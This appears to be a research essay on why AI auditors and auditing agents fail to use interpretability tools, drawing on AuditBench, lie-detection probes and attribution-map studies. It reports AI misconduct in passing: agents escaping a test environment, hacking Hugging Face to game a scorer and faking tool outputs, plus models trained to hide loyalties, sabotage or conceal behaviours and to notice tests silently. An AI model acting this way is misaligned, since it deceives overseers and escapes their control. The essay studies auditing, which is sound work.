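*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide what access outside evaluators get, and that they often grant only black-box access. It describes access to activations, weights and other internals as "currently highly limited". Evaluators without this access never had the outputs of white-box tools, so they did not leave them unused in the sense of premise 1.

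Developers have reasons to refuse evaluators access to a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model and perhaps even to recover its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators query its internals remotely, or by inviting them to work on site. Either arrangement would at least give evaluators access to interpretability tools, and one of Norman's gulfs could then become the obstacle to using them.

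How much an evaluator loses without access depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks, or probes, to carry out audits. They varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. One audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

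$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics $x$, and $a$ records which group the person belongs to. If a model gives one group an average score of 0.60 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. An auditor can estimate this gap from the outputs alone. Access to the internals reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. An auditor who has to report only the gap can reasonably leave a feature dashboard unused.

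In lie detection, by contrast, extra data only partly made up, on average, for a lack of access to a model's hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues tested probes on four large language models and scored how well they separated lies from honest replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

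A probe takes in activations directly as numbers, so it has no display to interpret and no gulf to cross. Its advantage over a probe given only text comes from the information in the activations, which an auditor without access to them lacks, however well designed the tools are. But even with full access and all the data, the probes averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had, and on some of the new kinds, more access to the model made them worse.

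An investigation at OpenAI shows how outsiders work when they have plenty of material but cannot query the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices to understand what the agents had done. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

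The investigators did have about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning. According to Greenblatt's (2026) post announcing the report, they worked out why agents had joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents had deliberately faked. These auditors knew what they wanted to find out and made extensive use of the evidence they had. If the report contains little about the model's internals, the terms of access are enough to explain why.

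### Time, mandate and standards of evidence

Even an evaluator with access may have only a few days. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days. It reported that the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions but could tell which of two conversations was an evaluation 80% of the time. An auditor would want to look inside the model to find out how often it noticed a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers used an activation oracle to do this in one test scenario and found very high rates of unspoken awareness.

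Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic published the model's system card early the next month. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026), a commentary on the release, argues that days are not enough for outside testers. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of an incident like the one at OpenAI, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

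A short deadline and a wide gulf are separate reasons an explanation might go unused, because the width of Norman's gulfs doesn't depend on how much time someone has. But the two can interact. A wide gulf takes effort to cross, so a tool that takes a week to learn is useless in a three-day audit, while one with plain-language output might not be. If evaluators say they had no time for a tool, a researcher would have to ask how long it would have taken them to use it before ruling out a gulf.

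A limited mandate is easier to separate from Norman's gulfs, because his stages start from a goal and an agreement can remove that goal. The investigators at OpenAI had no authority to assess the company's safeguards or its planned remedies, so they had no reason to seek evidence about either. The law may not require an investigation at all. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

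Some rules require auditors to use internal evidence. Anthropic's procedure for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a rating, on a five-point scale, of how much the decoded internal state behind each behaviour reveals about the model's motivations. The rater has to consult the readings, however hard they are to interpret. A standard of evidence can also give an auditor good reason to set an output aside. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that one tool's descriptions of activations may be invented, but researchers treat consistent mentions of a concept at several positions as solid evidence. An auditor who follows this standard will not act on a single striking description, even after understanding it.

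Research on another kind of audit suggests that such rules may matter more than convenience. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studied standards for auditing probabilistic genotyping software, which helps forensic laboratories interpret mixed DNA samples. It recommends that standards specify who is responsible, the minimum auditors must do and the intermediate steps they must take. It also warns that fitting an audit tool to its users' current perspectives and practices can make it less effective. Norman would usually advise the designer to move the system towards the user. If the audit is partly meant to correct the user's habits, following that advice could make the audits worse even if it made the tool more popular.

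Interviews with auditors could help separate these causes if the interviewers ask the right questions. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) asked people who audit AI systems how they chose their tools, who made the decision, what the audit cost, and what "pain points" they met in using the tools. Asking who decided is useful because the person who struggles with a tool may not be the one who chose it. Asking about pain points could reveal a gulf, but mainly among people who had already started using the tool. Someone who looked at a dashboard once and went back to chat might have nothing to report.

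Published audits could supply some of the missing information. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting evaluations that covers the auditors' expertise and time commitment, the system documentation they received and the specialised tools or software they had. A completed checklist would show which auditors lacked access or time. To identify the other kinds of non-use, a report would also have to record which outputs the auditors opened, how they interpreted them and what they did next.

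Experiments with auditing agents already produce such a record, because the software can log every tool call and every message that follows. These experiments provide the best support for Premise 1. The agents in AuditBench had tools, a budget for using them and instructions to find a hidden behaviour, so lack of access or mandate cannot explain why some of them disregarded a relevant feature. Some auditing agents never call a tool they have.

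## From an audit question to a tool query: the gulf of execution

A language model calls a tool by writing a line or two of text, so writing the call can hardly be the obstacle. But the model must first decide what to ask, and Norman's gulf of execution consists mostly of such decisions. Researchers can test how far these decisions explain why auditing agents leave tools unused by making some of the decisions for an agent and seeing whether it then succeeds more often.

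### From a suspected loyalty to a query

One version of PRISM-4 subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy. An auditor who doesn't know this might start by asking whether the model hides a loyalty. The auditor can type that question into a chat window, but the model has learned not to confess. A sparse autoencoder takes only activation vectors as input, so the auditor has to decide which vectors to look at and which features matter.

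Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind PRISM-4, has 80 layers. A prompt of 200 tokens therefore produces 16,000 activation vectors, and the auditor can't tell from the word "loyalty" which of them to read. To use an attribution map, the auditor also has to choose which part of the output to explain and, for some methods, a baseline input to compare with the real one.

In Norman's scheme, a choice is part of forming the intention if changing it would change the question, and part of specifying the action sequence if changing it would change only the question's form. The last column of the table shows which person or agent made each choice for the feature list in AuditBench.

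| Choice | Example for the loyalty question | Stage | Who chose in AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Read features instead of chatting | Forming the intention | The agent |
| Prompts | The same border dispute with different countries | Forming the intention | The researchers |
| Output to explain | The sentence that excuses one side | Forming the intention | Nobody, because the list does not explain a particular output |
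| Layer | Late enough for the model to have settled on a view | Forming the intention | The researchers |
| Token position | The name of each country | Forming the intention | The researchers |
| Features | Any that concern sympathy for a government | Forming the intention | The researchers, by automatic filtering |
| Search words and position numbers | "Russia" or "Russian foreign policy" | Specifying the action sequence | Nobody, because the tool has no settings |
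| Sending the query | One tool call | Executing the action | The agent |

Nearly all of these choices involve semantic distance. A slider for the layer would make the query easier to enter, but it would not help the auditor choose a layer.

The prompts are probably the hardest choice, because choosing them well requires a guess about the answer. The preference for Russia appears only in policy discussions, so the auditor has to start one. But an auditor who thinks to ask PRISM-4 about Russian policy can do so in the chat window and read the reply. The features are most useful before then, when a label might suggest the question.

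### How AuditBench tests an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 target models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours range from constant flattery to slipping encoded messages about AI welfare into synthetic data. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

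The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on edited transcripts in which it revealed nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used such transcripts, but added the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it produced more secretive models. Because the researchers had also taught each behaviour in two ways, there are four models per behaviour.

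The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked with 13 tool configurations. One had only chat. The other 12 each added one tool to chat, which was a black-box tool in four configurations, a white-box tool in five and a scaffolded black-box tool in three. The four black-box tools were prefilling, user sampling, text completion and Petri, an automated auditor that had already held conversations with the target. The investigator could read summaries of 50 of these conversations and open the full transcripts.

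Each configuration had 16 runs on each model, or 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if at least one guess was correct. A vague guess, such as "the model is biased", did not count.

This task is easier than a real audit in two ways. An agent that ranks the right answer tenth scores as well as one that is sure of it. The agent is also told that the model has a planted behaviour, so it never has to consider that the model might be harmless. The score therefore measures whether the agent found the right idea, not whether it would have reached the right verdict.

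A check of the transcripts also revealed a mistake in the KTO training data that had taught some models to write the user's next message after finishing their own. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues gives a success rate of about 37% for chat alone, while the current paper gives 35.5%.

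### Results with each kind of tool

Adding plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion to chat made no real difference, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the rate for chat alone would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.355 \times 0.645}{896}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Runs on the same model tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger, and a difference of one point means nothing.

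The same three tools did far better with scaffolding. Prefilling rose to 51.6%, user sampling to 53.2% and text completion to 58.0%, which made them the three best configurations.

The white-box results depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The table compares the average of the five white-box tools with chat alone.

| How the target learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change with a white-box tool |
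|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Activation oracles and steering with a vector derived from confessions were the best of the five tools, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the SAE helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall.

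The SAE's best-known success is in the case of PRISM-4's bias against AI regulation, where it raised the agent's successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from 672 pairings of a tool with a target model. They had also used this model and eleven others to tune the filter that decides which features the agent sees. Other tools did better on it. The activation oracle had 14 successful runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion had 15 each. The case shows that an agent can turn a feature label into a good question, but it gives little idea of how often that happens.

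### Why good evidence failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. They measured what each tool reveals by testing it without an investigator. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the behaviour and judged whether each output would have led an auditor towards it.

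A judge who knows the answer will probably find clues that an auditor would miss, although the instructions to reject subtle signals were meant to prevent this. For the SAE, the comparison is also inexact because both tests used features from a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the investigator received features from 50 prompts and so had much more to read.

The researchers give three explanations for the gap, but only one, that agents under-use their tools, clearly concerns the gulf of execution. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. According to the March summary, agents often used a tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.

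An agent that never calls the text completion tool has not formed the intention to use it. The tool continues a piece of raw text, which has no obvious connection to the agent's goal of exposing a hidden behaviour. To see the connection, the agent has to realise that a model may reveal in an imaginary memo what it would deny in conversation. It then has to think of a suitable memo.

Agents also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. We can't tell from a log of tool calls whether the agent never formed the intention to steer the target away from its usual responses, or had that intention but failed to specify the action because it picked the wrong words.

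The investigator's instructions may also explain some of the under-use. They called for strategic tool use and included the warning "Do not spend turns using a tool just because it exists." An agent that tried text completion twice and returned to chat may have been following these instructions.

The next explanation, distraction by noise, is almost the opposite of under-use. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they suited some hidden behaviours better than others. With Petri, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a concern for animal welfare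 in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

These agents understood the summaries and acted on them, so neither gulf explains their failure. They relied too heavily on misleading output. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. An experienced auditor might learn to discount such confessions, in which case the agent erred at the interpreting stage. If nobody could tell a false confession from a true one, the failure comes from the tool's lack of faithfulness rather than from any stage.

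Sheshadri and colleagues' remaining explanation is that agents failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One example is the agents that saw a feature for competitive programming problems but never suspected the model of faking its test results. In Norman's terms, they failed to evaluate what they had read against their goal, or to form a new intention from it. The tool's language is probably not the only cause, since agents mistook another model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described it in plain English. Forming a hypothesis is a separate problem from entering a query.

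The agent called the feature list in exactly the same way for the model that opposed regulation and for the one that cheated on programming problems. The gulf of execution was equally narrow for both, so it can't explain why agents often succeeded with one model and failed to follow up the clue in the other.

### What the white-box experiments leave untested

The strongest evidence of under-use comes from black-box tools, mainly text completion and prefilling. The agent had much less opportunity to under-use the white-box tools. One call returned the complete feature list, so more calls would have added nothing. Steering replaced the ordinary chat tool, so the agent received a steered reply to every message.

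The researchers had also made most of the decisions in the earlier table. For the SAE, they ran 50 preset prompts, read layer 50 and took the 50 strongest features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features about punctuation, single words and generic assistant behaviour. It then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the remaining features at each position fitted a common theme, and the tool discarded positions below 0.4. The logit lens and the activation oracle also took no settings from the agent. With steering, the agent wrote its own prompts, but the researchers had fixed the vector, the layer and the strength.

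The researchers did this work in advance because raw white-box output was too long and noisy for the agents, and the SAE and activation oracle needed several stages of filtering before they were usable. But this meant the agents never had to choose layers, positions or features themselves, so the modest white-box results can't show that agents are bad at choosing them.

Presets also have a drawback that Hutchins and colleagues would recognise, since a specialised interface makes some questions impossible to ask. The preset prompts are mostly questions about the model itself, such as what it is not allowed to say or what a lie detector would reveal. The tool made the one query the researchers had chosen easy to run but allowed no other, so an agent that had begun to suspect a preference for Russia could not ask for the features active during a discussion of a border dispute.

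The filter could remove evidence as well as noise. It is instructed to reject features about model identity and about AI systems as objects. One of the 14 hidden behaviours is subtle self-promotion, and some of the features that would reveal it might be among those rejected. An auditor with access to the full list could have decided to keep them.

### Scaffolding as a test of premise 5

If Premise 5 is right, putting a tool into the auditor's terms should raise both its use and the auditor's success. Scaffolding nearly does this for execution. With scaffolded text completion, an agent can give a hint in its own words, such as "political loyalties", and a helper model turns it into as many as 100 pieces of text for the target to continue. The helper is also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement from about 35% to 58% did not come from using a more intelligent model as the helper.

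The helper's instructions did include advice, however, such as opening with "INTERNAL MEMO:" or trying diary entries, debug logs and sentences that break off just before a confession. Experienced auditors build up this kind of knowledge through practice. In Norman's terms, the designers moved the system towards the user by doing some of the user's thinking in advance.

This helped a lot with a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Agents with chat alone rarely discovered this behavior, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from imaginary users, some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. The agents then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. They succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both of which had been trained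 with SFT not to confess.

But scaffolding gave the agent more evidence as well as making it easier to ask for. The plain tool returns one reply per call, while the scaffolded tool can return 100, which use up almost none of the agent's 25,000-token limit because tool outputs don't count towards it. A fairer test of the gulf would give an agent with the plain tool 100 replies to prompts chosen at random. If that agent also reached 58%, the gain would come from the quantity of evidence and not from an easier way to ask.

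The gains also depended on the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO, presumably because such models readily continue documents like their training data. But on transcript-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. An easier query does not help much if the target's answers still reveal nothing. AuditBench therefore supports premise 5 for black-box tools on some models, but it provides no comparable test for white-box tools because it offered them only with presets.

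### An audit that interpretability tools helped to win

The investigator that Anthropic introduced in 2025 got more from its tools. Its task was to find a goal that a single model had learned to keep secret. Four human teams had played the same auditing game before, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found the goal, which was to exploit flaws in the process that rewarded the model during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the investigator had tools similar to those of the human teams.

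Working alone, the agent won 13% of the time. It tended to become fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. This improvement doesn't mean that any agent became better at using its tools. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$$

or 43% of the time. Pooling mainly gives the auditor more chances to start from a good idea, although something still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

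Anthropic describes interpretability tools as key to winning, which appears to contradict the weak white-box results in AuditBench. However, it says the same of semantic search over the target's training data, so the wins can't be credited to interpretability alone. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, and they warn that its results there may be unrepresentative.

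The model's training may explain much of the difference. *Would this change your answer?* points out that narrow training often leaves a concept active even when the prompt has nothing to do with it. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place, which works on models from the 2025 game. Almost any prompt will do in such cases, so the auditor doesn't have to make the hardest choice in forming a query. AuditBench's document-trained models, whose training drew on the same game, are also the ones on which white-box tools gave an advantage, at least with SFT.

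### Stronger investigators and freer queries

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. Later experiments in 2026 used stronger agents and let them make more of the choices.

In *Would this change your answer?*, the main investigator was Claude Opus 4.8. It read a conversation in which a model had done something unexpected and judged whether a specific change to the prompt would change that behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function, and Claude had to judge whether renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would make a difference. Renaming them reduced the error from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30.

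The agent could make up to five tool calls before answering. With an SAE or a natural language autoencoder, it chose up to 32 token positions per call. With an activation oracle, it chose a passage and wrote its own question. AuditBench had made these choices for its investigator, whereas this agent had to make them itself and could choose badly.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. On Gemma, the researchers varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions from 16 to 64. They measured how well the agent ranked true claims above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changes in this score ranged from a loss of 0.012 to a gain of 0.004, all too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as investigators. Claude Fable 5 then adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, also without improving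 the results.

In another test relevant to the gulf of execution, the researchers gave the agent the natural language autoencoder's description of every token at once for conversations shorter than 800 tokens, so it didn't have to choose which positions to query. This didn't improve its predictions either, which suggests that poor choices of position weren't the obstacle.

*Would this change your answer?* gives examples in which the tools' output improved the agent's answer and others in which it misled the agent, so the agents weren't simply ignoring it. The output described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. For this task, the weak point seems to be premise 2, that the outputs contain information relevant to the verdict. The task is narrower than an audit, though, because the agent is given a specific claim and doesn't have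 to think of one.

*Pando* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. Its agent received ten examples of a model's decisions, with or without the output of white-box tools, and had to predict further decisions, but did not have to form a query. The tool output helped only when it singled out the input features that had determined the decision. *Pando* also warns that an apparent gain from a white-box tool may come from better questioning of the model, so a fair comparison must give the black-box auditor the same questions and answers.

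The benefit of white-box tools still varies with the target when using them takes up some of an agent's limited turns. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models to give biased answers according to a patient's race, gender or age. Their auditor, the open model Gemma 4 31B, had 15 turns to find the bias, and each request for interpretability output used two of them. Six requests would have left only three turns for conversation. The auditor first saw examples of the output beside ten of the target's answers, so it knew what a request would return.

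In 163 biased models, all three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its score for finding age bias by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The tools took the same effort to use and had the same controls for every bias, so again the gulf of execution can't explain the difference. What the target revealed seems to matter more. When the auditor used only conversation, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the target mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

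The same query could also return much better evidence from one model than from another. Wang and colleagues compared two models that had learned to recommend low doses for Asian patients and gave the same biased answer to the same medical question. They used a Jacobian lens, which shows words associated with a model's internal activity. For the model with better medical knowledge, the lens displayed "minimal" and "minimizing" beside the reference to the patient's race. For the weaker model, it displayed only the reference to race, so an auditor would have had to guess what the model did with the patient's race.

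*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey of interpretability research, concludes that current tools of this kind don't clearly help auditing agents and calls the problem an open challenge. Its evidence is the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. Together, though, the 2026 experiments suggest that a stronger agent with more control over its queries won't necessarily get more from white-box tools.

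### How far agents can stand in for people

Sheshadri and colleagues designed the agent in AuditBench to work as a thoughtful human investigator would. It keeps a research log and a file on each suspected behaviour. An agent is a practical substitute for human experts, who are few and cannot replay an auditing game once they have learned the answer. It can repeat the game thousands of times from the same starting point.

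That identical starting point also distinguishes agents from human auditors. A person who struggles with a feature dashboard on Monday may know by Friday which labels to distrust and which prompts tend to be informative. In Norman's terms, that person has moved towards the system. An agent that starts each run afresh can learn only within that run. Its results are therefore most informative about beginners who have read the documentation, and may lead us to overestimate how much scaffolding an experienced person would need.

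Other differences between agents and people could make the agents' results overstate how well people would do. An agent can read descriptions of hundreds of tokens without getting tired, and it receives a feature list as plain text instead of a crowded page. In *Automating interpretability with agents* (Parkhamchuk and Payne), an agent's explanations of SAE features scored 82%, while those of human experts scored 58%, although the scoring method may have limited what the results could show.

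Anthropic found that some of its agent's failures resembled those of human auditors, but that the agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in a way a person would not. The company concluded that this limits what its experiments can show about which tools would help people. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the same work, also stresses the demands that auditing makes on an agent's memory and use of tools. An agent that forgets an informative feature after twenty messages will look like an auditor who ignored it, even though a person with a notebook might have used that feature.

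In practice, developers often have people and agents work together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person examined five models with the help of an auditing agent. The person identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. Unlike AuditBench, this test included models with nothing to find, so the auditor could also have failed by raising a false alarm. But it was easier in one way, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

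## Reading attribution maps and feature dashboards: the gulf of evaluation

Once a query has run, the auditor has to read the result. Noisy output distracted some of the agents in AuditBench, and a human auditor usually has to make sense of a coloured attribution map or a crowded feature dashboard. In Norman's scheme, the reader perceives the display, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Each stage requires knowledge that the display doesn't provide.

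### One decision and the rule behind it

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model treats people differently according to where they live. The model in this invented case scores each applicant as

$$F = 3 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{postcode}$$

where postcode is 1 for people who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else. The auditor can't see this formula. What they have is an attribution map for each decision, with blue on the inputs that raised the score and red on those that lowered it.

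To perceive the map, the auditor must know what each colour means and whether two maps use the same scale. If the software scales the colours separately for each map, the deepest red on one may stand for a much smaller number than the same red on another.

The auditor then has to interpret the colour as a quantity. Integrated gradients is one of the methods that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried out on people. It gives input $i$ the attribution

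$$a_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the applicant, $\bar{x}$ is a baseline to compare the applicant with, and the integral is the average gradient along the path between them. The lender's model has the same gradient everywhere, 3 for income and −2 for postcode, so each feature's attribution is its gradient times the applicant's difference from the baseline on that feature.

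Suppose an applicant has income 1 and postcode 0, and the baseline is zero for both inputs. The attributions are 3 for income and 0 for postcode, so the map shows strong colour on income and none on postcode. A second applicant has the same income but lives in the district, so their postcode is 1, and their attributions are 3 for income and −2 for postcode. If the tool's builder had chosen a baseline with postcode 1, both applicants' postcode attributions would be different.

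| Applicant | Score | Postcode attribution, baseline 0 | Postcode attribution, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1, postcode 0 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| Income 1, postcode 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Every number in the table is correct and comes from the same model. The first applicant's 0 means only that their postcode matches the baseline's. An auditor who concludes from the 0 that the model ignores postcode has misinterpreted it.

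*Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist, 2024) discusses SHAP, a popular attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. It illustrates SHAP's value with a person who learns that a loan denial depended mainly on the ratio of debt to income and not on demographic factors. That explanation may be true of the one denial and useful to the person refused. But an auditor could easily repeat the mistake about the postcode by taking it as evidence that the lender's model makes no use of demographic factors.

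Even an auditor who interprets the map correctly still has to evaluate it. The question concerns the rule across people, and the map describes one person, much as the meter on Hutchins and colleagues' water tank gives the level to someone who wants the rate. The remedy is also the same. The auditor takes two readings and divides:

$$\frac{a_2 - a_1}{x_2 - x_1} = \frac{-2 - 0}{1 - 0} = -2$$

The other baseline gives (0 − 2)/(1 − 0), which is also −2, so the comparison removes the effect of the baseline. But the auditor has to think of making the comparison and find two applicants who differ only in postcode. In a real model, whose inputs interact, the answer could also vary between pairs of applicants. The auditor still has to decide from law or policy whether a two-point penalty is unfair.

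Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, describe this gap in general terms. People want to know why a model gave a particular output, and most methods replace that with a proxy question, how much each input contributed. People also tend to explain by contrast, saying why one thing happened and not another. The alternative that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose builds the contrast into the display:

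$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)} = \log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + \log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

The last term is the weight of evidence that $e$ provides for hypothesis $h$ over hypothesis $h'$. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, the fever adds log 2 in favour of flu, however common flu is. Ten machine learning practitioners tried a tool based on this idea. Most used it successfully to answer questions, but some struggled with the first term on the right, the odds before any evidence. The display was closer to the question people ask, but its users still had to learn how to read it.

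### The same stages on a feature page

A feature dashboard looks easier to read because its label is in ordinary words, but this can also make the work of interpreting it harder to notice. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The highlighted words on one feature's page include "station", "static" and "Stanford", so a reader would infer that the feature stands for words beginning with "sta". It seems to cover all of them except "state", which has its own feature. An expert discovered this only by comparing the two features' examples side by side. Each label was accurate on its own page, but neither page showed that the boundary between the features was arbitrary.

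An auditor reading a Neuronpedia page also has to work out how the texts that activate a feature fit together with its effect on the model's output. The page has panels for both, and *From Input to Output* (2026) points out that neither fully characterises the feature. The auditor then has to ask whether the feature behaves the same way in the conversations under audit, because the examples on the page come from a general body of text.

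Readers who see a label first may skip most of this. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia's label linked to instructions for web development. Texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature, which was actually about the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled as representing third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone who read the example texts before the label would probably have noticed all the film titles.

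Zhong (2026) points out in *GFGE*, a general framework for explanations of AI systems, that two people may derive different meanings from the same display. Researchers therefore have to observe readers to find out whether they have understood it, and began doing so some years before feature dashboards became common.

### Early experiments with people

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five had SHAP, and six had a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input, so software can plot the model itself. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age.

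Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Many also overlooked that the plots had different axis ranges, so they misjudged how much each input had contributed.

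Two participants reacted as the gulf account would predict. One complained that the tool offered no interpretation and was only "a visualization". The other couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores, became sceptical and largely stopped relying on it. But most of the 11 participants relied too heavily on the tools.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience to measure how well they could read the same plots. They asked them to describe what the score axis represented. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described it accurately, and for the other two kinds of plot, 1.9% did. About half didn't understand the axis at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

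Roughly half the respondents had received plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows they had paid some attention to the content. But they rated the model as no less ready for use and were no more likely to mention a suspicion about it.

The survey is also a small test of premise 5, that narrowing the distance raises both use and success. People read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's, with more confidence and less mental effort, so the gulf was narrower at the interpreting stage. When the plots were rearranged, the additive model's users were also less confident than SHAP users that the model was reasonable. But whether or not the plots were rearranged, they rated the model about as ready for use as SHAP users did and voiced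 suspicions no more often. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two tools explained different models, though the models were about equally accurate. It suggests that plots that are easier to read may make people doubt a model more without changing how ready for use they think it is.

Adebayo and colleagues studied that last step more directly. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and an attribution map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, and others had one of four faults.

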